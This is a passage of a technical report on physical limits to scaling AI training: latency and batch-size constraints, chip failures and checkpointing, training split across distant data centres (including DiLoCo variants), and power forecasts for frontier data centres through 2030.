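Delays set a harder limit than bandwidth, because buying more chips doesn't shorten them. The weights must be updated after one batch before the next can begin, and within a batch the data has to pass through the layers in order. Every run must therefore satisfy

number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer ≤ length of the run

Epoch AI worked out a case with batches of 60 million tokens and a run of nine months. The delay per layer comes from measurements on existing hardware. Starting and finishing even a tiny matrix multiplication on an A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, and an all-reduce within a server takes about 9.2. A layer has four multiplications in sequence, and each batch goes through the layer forwards and backwards:

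8 × (4.5 + 9.2) ≈ 110 microseconds

Epoch AI used 120 microseconds. Its report describes the number of layers as roughly the cube root of the number of parameters *N*, but this is only a proportionality. Taken literally, it would give a model of 700 trillion parameters almost 90,000 layers. The calculation in the notes uses a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to the models of the Chinchilla study:

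layers = 0.088 × *N*^0.27

For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, this gives 120. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the condition becomes

(20*N* ÷ 60 million) × 0.088 × *N*^0.27 × 0.00012 seconds ≤ 9 months

The largest *N* that satisfies it is about 670 trillion, which Epoch AI rounds to 700 trillion. The six-times rule then gives the training compute:

6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120 × (7 × 10¹⁴)² ≈ 6 × 10³¹ FLOP

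Such a model would have about 900 layers and train on more than 200 million batches, at about a tenth of a second each. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a training step on Meta's cluster of 98,000 chips takes about 20 seconds on average, so today's runs are a long way from the limit.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the limit for a three-month run at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. They assumed shorter delays (36 microseconds per layer) but much smaller batches (4 million tokens), with 100 layers. They expected the ratio of batch size to depth to stay roughly constant as both grow.

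The estimates depend heavily on the batch size, although they look close. In Epoch AI's formula, doubling the batch size triples the largest possible run. The assumed batch size of 60 million tokens comes from speculation about GPT-4. With batches of 4 million tokens and all else equal, the largest possible run would fall to about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only four times the run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

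Communication between servers also adds to the delay. In a standard InfiniBand network, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers taking part. Epoch AI calculated that in a cluster of 300 million H100s, with each multiplication spread over many servers, the delay would reach 400 microseconds per layer and the largest run would be 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### How far can batches grow?

A gradient calculated from a sample of text is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the update. Averaging over a larger batch of text reduces the noise, and at first doubling the batch halves the number of updates needed. Once the estimate is precise enough, enlarging the batch further barely reduces that number. The critical batch size is roughly the point where this transition occurs.

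A widely used formula describes the trade-off. If *K* is the number of updates needed to reach a given quality and *D* is the number of tokens, then

(*K*/*K*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*D*/*D*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

where *K*ₘᵢₙ and *D*ₘᵢₙ are the fewest updates and the fewest tokens that could be enough. The formula defines the critical batch size as *D*ₘᵢₙ/*K*ₘᵢₙ. At that size a run needs twice the minimum of each. A developer in a hurry can use larger batches, but would have to process more text for the same result.

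The critical batch size probably grows with the size of the run, but researchers disagree about how quickly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reasoned that the critical batch size depends on how much a model still has to learn. As a model improves, its remaining errors get harder to detect, so it takes more text to find a useful correction. From this they derived that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, or the cube root of the number of tokens.

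Measurements since then point to faster growth. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit by Zhang and colleagues from experiments with a model of 302 million parameters:

critical batch size = 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens

Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size changed little with model size when the amount of training text stayed the same. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses their formula to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, with a safety margin of 20%. For the longest run, the formula gives a batch size of about 4 million tokens.

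Other researchers have measured the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model for a fixed amount of text. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this from the critical batch size, which concerns the trade-off between efficiency and batch size. The formula above implies that the smallest possible batch is the most efficient, so it doesn't explain why an optimum exists. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) therefore modelled the trained model's error as a sum of terms for model size, batch size and number of updates. Fitted to 246 results from earlier training runs, his formula implies that the optimal batch size grows as *D*^0.566 and does not depend on model size.

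| Estimate | Type of batch size | Increase in batch size for 10 times as many tokens | Increase in number of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | Critical | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| *Power Lines* | Optimal | 2.4-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues' fit | Critical | 3.0-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Schaipp | Optimal | 3.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | 4.9-fold | 2.1-fold |

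The number of batches still rises in every row, so larger batches postpone the latency wall without removing it. But the differences between rows have a large effect on the threshold for efficient training. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replaced their baseline with a result from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, the threshold on H100s rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered this rather optimistic. They also treated DeepSeek's figure as a critical batch size, although Schaipp lists it as an optimal one.

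Replacing the fixed batch size of 60 million tokens in Epoch AI's case with Zhang and colleagues' fit also raises the latency wall, from 6 × 10³¹ to about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But a run at that limit would use batches of 4 billion tokens, and the fit comes from a model about 1,300 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

There is also evidence against extending such a curve indefinitely. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a way to measure the critical batch size during a single training run, by restarting from a saved point with different batch sizes and finding the largest one that still matches a smaller batch after the same number of tokens. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the critical size in those experiments started small, grew rapidly and then levelled off. Developers can use the early growth by enlarging the batch as training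 proceeds. Meta, for example, raised it from 4 million to 16 million tokens while training Llama 3.1 405B. But if the critical size does level off, longer training will not keep allowing larger batches.

A different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, may also help. Most language models have used AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, works better with large batches. The researchers used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For most of the training, the batch size was twice that of a comparison run with AdamW. When they increased the batch size gradually at the start, the Muon run produced a better model. If a twofold gain in batch size also holds for much larger models, it would move the latency wall by a factor of three.

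### Fewer layers and faster links

A developer could also build wider models with fewer layers. Wider matrices give each chip a larger block to work on, and fewer layers mean fewer steps in sequence. In the case Epoch AI considers, halving the number of layers allows a training run three times as large, the same gain as doubling the batch.

The evidence that this would work is thin. The formula for the number of layers describes what developers did, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much a different shape harms a model's performance. Epoch AI mentions experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of quality. But those layers were present during training, and a model trained without them might learn less.

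The effect of faster links is easier to calculate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeated their simulation with improved versions of the H100's network.

| Change | Largest efficient dense run (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ | – |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5-fold |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 20-fold |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 2,500-fold |
| Shorter delays and unlimited bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 4,500-fold |

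The two improvements achieve far more together than separately, because removing only one bottleneck leaves training limited by the other. The paper concludes that better links could extend efficient training by at most a factor of 100, but the gain in its own simulation is 2,500-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the combined improvement may be unrealistically optimistic, since cutting the delay between chips tenfold would bring it close to the time a chip takes to read its own memory. Money could also run out before these limits apply. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

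### Larger groups of linked chips

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) distinguishes scaling up, which makes a single node more powerful, from scaling out, which joins many nodes into a cluster. In the 2024 model, a node is eight linked chips. Nvidia has since scaled up to 72 chips with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips joined by NVLink. Each chip's NVLink connection is also twice as fast as the H100's.

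A rough calculation shows how much this changes. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, which treats each linked group as one large chip, the threshold set by bandwidth is proportional to

(*n* × *B*² × *M* ÷ *C*²)²

Here *n* is the number of chips in the group. For each chip, *B* is the bandwidth to the outside network, *M* the memory bandwidth and *C* the arithmetic speed. Increasing *n* from 8 to 72 raises the threshold 81-fold. But a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at equal precision and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. If its connection to the outside network is no faster, these differences lower the threshold about sevenfold. Overall, the threshold rises about 12-fold, to around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

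Doubling the bandwidth between racks would raise the formula's result another 16-fold. Delays, rather than bandwidth, would then set the threshold for efficient training, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger groups therefore change the 2024 model's assumption about bandwidth but not its assumptions about batch size or depth.

Google instead links up to 9,216 TPUv7 chips in one group, using optical circuit switches that redirect light from one fibre to another with small mirrors. These switches avoid converting the signal to electricity and back, and they let operators rearrange the connections between blocks of chips. Each TPU connects directly to only a few neighbours, so distant chips communicate through others. These groups differ even more from the eight-chip servers in the model, but their fast links don't eliminate the delay of starting each multiplication.

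Link speeds have roughly kept pace with chips over the longer term. Between the V100 and H100 servers in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's data, arithmetic speed and network bandwidth both grew about eightfold, although bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed in the second generation of that period. Epoch AI found that the bandwidth of network switch chips grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year from 2001 to 2023, while the performance of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If switch bandwidth grows at the lower end of that range, links will gradually fall behind chips.

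Real networks are also less uniform than the one in the 2024 model, which assumed equal connections between all servers. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta cluster of more than 100,000 chips spread over several neighbouring buildings. The delay between chips in different racks of the same zone is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The network between zones can carry only about a third of what the chips could send. Meta's engineers keep each copy of the model within one zone or building, so that only data-parallel traffic has to cross the slowest links.

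### When chips fail

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that chips never fail, though they expected failures in clusters of a million chips to be difficult but manageable. Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. That is only one interruption per chip every 5.8 years, but if chips fail independently, doubling their number halves the time between failures.

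Two later figures from Meta differ from this rate. A recurring job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, about 40% below Llama 3's rate if each server held eight chips. But for 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as expected from the 32,000-chip rate. Newer equipment or a more complicated network might explain the difference. The table extends each rate in proportion to the number of chips.

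| Number of chips | Llama 3's rate | Rate on 32,000 chips | Rate on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other data needed to resume training. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

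√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving stops the chips for 10 seconds and a failure interrupts them every 3.1 hours, engineers should save about every 8 minutes, and the chips would lose about 4% of their time to saving and repeated work. With a failure every 18 minutes, engineers should save every two and a half minutes, and the chips would lose about 14% of their time.

Restarting takes more time. Finding replacement machines from scratch can take up to five minutes, so engineers keep spares ready. The chips must also reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes. Even after heavy work on all of these steps, Meta's engineers needed up to 10 minutes to recover at the largest scale. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44%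 of the time.

Effective training time is much higher on smaller clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, and Meta achieved 95–97% on 32,000.

Salpekar and colleagues divided the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that one failure would not stop the whole cluster. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others carry on with a smaller batch. The returning group fetches the current weights from the other groups and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. In tests on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The engineers found no significant loss of quality, but they checked this on only 256 chips and extrapolated. The method also depends on large batches, because it needs enough copies of the model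 that losing one matters little.

Some faults are hard to detect because a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to this, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption came from seven machines. Operators can't swap in a spare until they know which machine is faulty, and finding each cause on that job took between several hours and several days.

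At a million chips, failures would come every two to five minutes, so a three-minute stall after each one would take up most or all of the time between them. Keeping 80% of the time for training would require cutting stalls to between about 20 seconds and a minute. The data-movement threshold in the simplified model is 2.6 million H100s or more, so recovery has to improve a great deal before data movement becomes the tighter limit. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving several groups of chips the same training data, so that the remaining groups can supply a failed group's share of the gradient. In simulations of up to 600,000 chips, this scheme shortened training by 40–50% compared with ordinary duplication of the work, but it still needed two to three times as much computation as a run without duplication.

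## Can a training run be split between distant data centres?

A developer who trains one model in several data centres at once can use more electricity than any single site can supply. Forecasters rely on this workaround because it replaces the power limit of one campus with that of a region or country. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. They suggested splitting training between sites to get that much power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, also lists split training as a possible remedy for local power limits.

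### From one campus to a whole country

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that a single American campus could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated that a run spread across the whole country could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts.

The central estimate of the power available to a training run split between several sites is 8 gigawatts. American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 in 2030. Services other than AI would use about 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI assumed that one run could use 26% of those 30 gigawatts.

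The range is wide because AI gets the power left after other services take a large share. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable. If other services still take 60 gigawatts, 10% growth leaves about 3 gigawatts for the largest run and 30% growth leaves about 35.

Epoch AI's trend line reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. A training run of that size needs about 6 gigawatts, slightly more than the largest expected campus would have. According to Epoch AI, 5 gigawatts would be enough if the run lasted more than 300 days. The 2030 run would therefore need several sites only if campuses turn out smaller than 5 gigawatts or developers want shorter runs. Larger runs after 2030 would depend much more on being split between sites.

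### How distance and bandwidth limit a run

The simplest way to split a run between sites is data parallelism, where each site holds a full copy of the model. The sites then have to exchange gradients after every batch, and each exchange takes time for the signal to travel and time to transmit the data.

For the travel time, Epoch AI assumed an 11,000 km loop of fibre joining the major American data centres, which is a high estimate. Light in fibre moves at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and takes 55 milliseconds to go round. Adding up the gradients and distributing the total takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds:

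300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million updates

With batches of 60 million tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, that many updates would allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the compute of the trend-line run. If the delays inside each data centre add in full to the delays between them, the limit falls to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, still far above the trend.

Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Suppose that a model has 16 trillion parameters, each gradient takes 8 bits and all the data passes through one switch that carries 51.2 terabits per second. One exchange then takes

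2 × 16 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ (51.2 × 10¹²) = 5 seconds

In 300 days there is time for about 5 million exchanges, which caps the run at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A larger model has more gradients to send and also needs more batches. Combining the two gives

largest run = 3 × *T* × *B* × *W* ÷ *b*

where *T* is the length of the run in seconds, *B* the batch size in tokens, *W* the bandwidth in bits per second and *b* the number of bits per gradient. The largest run is therefore proportional to bandwidth.

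Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits (4,000 to 20,000 terabits) per second by 2030, because operators can run 8 to 32 switches in parallel between two sites and switches are getting faster. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 2 × 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI published a wider range, 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹, probably because its simulation also allowed runs as short as two months. Even the low end exceeds the trend-line run, so Epoch AI expected power to limit a multi-site run before bandwidth did. But the formula counts the entire run as time available for data transfer, so the chips could reach these sizes only by doing all their calculations while data is in transit.

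### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sets a stricter condition. The exchanges may add no more than 5% to the length of the run, even if every chip sits idle during them. (Terms vary here. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant sites, while Epoch AI calls this decentralized.)

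The analysts picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites. Together, the sites would have 10 gigawatts of power, enough for about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 30% utilization, these chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days.

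In the example, the chips train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The batch size is 1.1 billion tokens, so the run has about 1.8 million updates. Each batch takes 4.8 seconds to process. Signals take 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, and sending 72 trillion 16-bit gradients over links of 6 petabits per second takes another 190 milliseconds. The total of about 220 milliseconds is just under 5% of the time per batch and would lengthen the run by at most five days.

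The delay depends most on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from experiments on much smaller runs, whereas the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million. The chips would process a batch of that size in 0.27 seconds, so the same exchange would lengthen the run by about 80%. The travel time alone would add 9%, which faster links could not remove. Developers can avoid part of the delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still calculating those of the earlier ones.

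The network would cost about $410 million, mostly for burying the fibre. Epoch AI compares this with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the server racks. The estimate includes fibre and switches but not transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, the ring needs about 345,000 of them. At $10,000 each, they would raise the network's cost to almost $4 billion, still less than 2% of the cost of buildings and racks.

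### Which models have developers trained this way?

Google has published the clearest record of training split between data centres. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 TPUs in several data centres. Engineers split the model across the chips in each group and divided each batch between the groups. The network was fast enough to synchronize the groups after every batch. Google did the same for Gemini 2.5 with groups of 8,960 newer chips, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

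Neither paper gives the distance between the data centres. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, Google has demonstrated synchronous training between buildings at close to frontier scale, but not between regions.

*Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, reports that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters to train GPT-4.5, but does not say how far apart they were. It also quotes a paper on stabilizing the power use of training jobs, which describes jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". Such a job can exceed the power limit of a single building or site, but still depends on one regional power supply.

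The longest documented distance is 1,000 km. Epoch AI mentions a test in May 2025 in which Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres that far apart. The test shows that the method works at that distance, but Epoch AI does not say how long the training lasted, so the test is weak evidence about runs lasting months.

Microsoft has built a network for training models across distant data centres. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network that connects them to each other and to older AI supercomputers, and says the company added 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States in a year. Each Fairwater site can hold hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips.

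Microsoft wants the linked sites to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. *Multicluster training* cites a company executive who put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. Even if two sites could use all of that capacity, sending 16-bit gradients for a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 4 seconds, almost as long as it takes to process one batch in Epoch AI's example. The chips would therefore have to keep working during the exchange, or Microsoft would need faster links. Its November 2025 announcements do not name a model trained across both sites.

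### Synchronizing less often

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for an exchange after every batch. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that each site train alone for a while. Their algorithm, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", repeats four steps:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for *H* batches, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
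3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the sites average the differences.
4. A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. All sites continue from the result.

With *M* sites, the average in step 3 is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ*_start − *θ*_site)

where *θ* stands for the weights. Subtracting Δ from the starting weights would simply average the copies. DiLoCo's second optimizer also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, and this gives much better models than simple averaging.

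The sites communicate once every *H* batches, so they send *H* times less data. In the original experiments, Douillard and colleagues used eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than in synchronous training, and reported equally good results. However, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the outcome as a small loss of performance.

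The original algorithm still sends all the weights at once, and the chips wait while it does. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet. The run alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronization, so the chips were idle about 16% of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the model into fragments and sends them one after another while training continues. According to Epoch AI, this version needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism when it exchanges 4-bit numbers.

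In both versions, one slow or broken site still delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a system developed at Google that removes this dependence. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program. The program waits for a minimum number of groups (one, in most of the experiments), gives the others a little longer to report, and then merges what has arrived. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text since the last update. When a failed group returns, it catches up without stopping the rest.

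Google also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The comparison is presumably with conventional training over the same links, not on one campus. At 5 gigabits per second, sending 12 billion 16-bit gradients takes at least 38 seconds, so chips that had to wait after every batch would be idle most of the time. Douillard doesn't say how much text the model was trained on.

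### Does the model get worse?

The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so DiLoCo is not equivalent to ordinary training. The largest published comparison uses a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team compared training on eight independent groups of chips with a conventional run that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. They simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, assuming each chip fails once a year, a much higher rate than Meta saw.

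| | Conventional | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Average text score, with failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average vision score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average vision score, with failures | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Share of computing time put to use, with failures | 58% | 88% |

The differences in score are small, and neither method is always ahead. (Google's announcement gives 27% instead of 58% for the conventional run. The lower figure matches a system that cannot continue on fewer chips.) Results were mixed after further training to follow instructions. Without failures, the DiLoCo model scored higher than the conventional one on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

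Average scores could hide a modest loss of efficiency. Under conventional training, a smaller model's text score rose by only 2.7 points when the team increased its training text fivefold, from 260 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens. At that rate, wasting a third of the compute would lower the score by about 0.7 points, and similar runs differed by up to half a point. The team also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training.

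Adding sites seems to reduce the model's quality. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculated that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a conventional run, and 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much. In the 10-gigawatt example, that would waste almost half of the $150 billion of server racks to avoid building a network that costs a few billion at most. Large developers thus have good reason to pay for fibre and synchronize after every batch, unless the penalty disappears in larger models. Google's results suggest that it might. With 26 billion tokens, the smaller model was slightly worse under Decoupled DiLoCo, but with 1.3 trillion it was slightly better.

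Reinforcement learning is easier to split because most of the work consists of generating attempts, which distant chips can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines this way to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. If reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training compute, a slow connection between sites will matter less.

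### How close have these runs come to the frontier?

| Run | Communication | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, for comparison | – | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Gemini 2.5 | After every batch, probably between nearby buildings | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Covenant-72B | Infrequent, over the internet | about 6 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 | Every 100 batches, over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Largest quality test of Decoupled DiLoCo | Infrequent, between eight groups of chips | 3 × 10²² |

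The figure for Gemini 2.5 is Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI listed Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, as still in training in December 2025, and the model's developers published a paper in 2026. Its figure in the table is based on an assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The last figure comes from the six-times rule.

Training runs that synchronize infrequently still use about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs, and that internet-based runs would need five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. It considers them unlikely to catch up before 2030. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is manageable, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic, but volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble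 enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Why developers still prefer one campus

Fibre is cheap relative to chips, and developers can reduce idle time by using faster links or by computing while the sites exchange data. Engineering and construction pose more serious problems. Every long-distance link can fail, and the software for saving progress and scheduling work becomes more complicated. A developer also needs permits, skilled workers and materials in many places at once. A single campus is more flexible because it can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as future methods that might need more communication than long links can carry.

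Epoch AI replies that smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid. Utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and a developer with several sites can use spare capacity wherever it exists. Epoch AI cites a study that found 76 gigawatts of such capacity in the United States, provided data centres reduce their demand for a few hours a year. Another advantage, according to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, is that chips of different generations can work on the same run. In one experiment, the slowest groups of chips were 18% slower than the fastest, yet no group had to wait and the model was about as good as with full synchronization.

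Epoch AI nonetheless expects developers to seek the largest sites they can get and to split runs only when they must. The company Crusoe, for example, has designed a campus in Wyoming to grow from 1.8 gigawatts to 10.

No developer is publicly known to have split a completed frontier run because power ran short. Gemini 2.5's chips probably needed between 20 and 200 megawatts, which one large site could have supplied, and *Multicluster training* gives no reason for OpenAI's choice. The closest case is Microsoft, which in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance between its Fairwater sites to the availability of land and power, and calls spreading the work "at this point necessary". But in the same piece Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, says that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because others have not reached Microsoft's scale. Microsoft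 is describing a product it sells, although the money spent on fibre suggests that it expects customers to need it.

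## Can power and buildings be supplied fast enough?

At least two AI data centres passed 1 gigawatt in 2026, and the largest site has grown faster than researchers projected in early 2025. Builders did this by generating power on site, reusing old buildings and switching on each part of a site as soon as it was ready. But two of the three main forecasts for 2030 assume 4 gigawatts or more, and the largest site now under construction would reach less than 3 gigawatts.

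### Three forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report, Pilz and colleagues, and *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which EPRI produced with Epoch AI, forecast different things.

| Forecast | What it describes | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | What one American campus could obtain | 1–5 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues | The leading AI supercomputer, if the trend continues | 9 GW |
| EPRI | The largest training run, on one site or several | 4–16 GW |

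Epoch AI based the low end of its range on Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, and the high end on news reports that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a 5-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI thought a campus was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts, because it expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest American hub, to need about that much in 2030.

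Pilz and colleagues started from the 300 megawatts of Colossus in March 2025 and assumed that power needs would keep doubling every 13 months. By June 2030, 63 months later, this gives

300 × 2^(63/13) ≈ 8,600 megawatts

or about 9 gigawatts. Their summary rounds the trend to a doubling every year, which would give 11.

EPRI worked out how fast power has to grow if training compute continues on its trend:

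growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

It assumed that compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and run length by 1.1 to 1.2. For efficiency, it used 1.33 as the low case, the average of two estimates for AI chips. The high case of 1.52 adds one doubling over five years from the change to 8-bit arithmetic. The middle values give

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year

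and a simulation that varied all the inputs gave 2.2 to 2.9. EPRI applied these rates to a starting point of about 100 megawatts in early 2025. Five full years of growth would give 5 to 21 gigawatts, slightly more than the published range.

The power needs of the largest training runs had grown 2.2 times a year since 2018. EPRI's central growth rate is higher because it expected the length of runs to increase more slowly, though it acknowledges that developers might respond by accepting less compute. EPRI didn't model electricity supply, and says it is unclear whether 10-gigawatt runs will be feasible by 2030.

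### Testing the trend

The largest site had 300 megawatts in March 2025. If that figure had doubled every year, the largest site in September 2026 would have had about 850 megawatts. Epoch AI's ranking that month put Colossus 2, xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) second data centre in Memphis, first at 946 megawatts.

The two figures measure different things, however. Pilz and colleagues counted power for the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts only IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment. To estimate a facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies its IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. With this conversion, Colossus 2 has a total capacity of about 1,320 megawatts, over 50% more than the trend predicted.

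This result is fairly robust. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the whole facility probably has between 950 and 1,850 megawatts. Even the lower figure is above the trend. However, Pilz and colleagues counted each campus as a site, whereas Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. A data centre in Epoch AI's ranking may therefore be larger than any single cluster inside it.

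By 6 November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had become the largest by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. At Amazon's usual ratio of total power to IT power, the whole facility has about 1,240 megawatts, so Colossus 2 may still be larger by total power. Both are well above the 950 megawatts that yearly doubling predicts for November.

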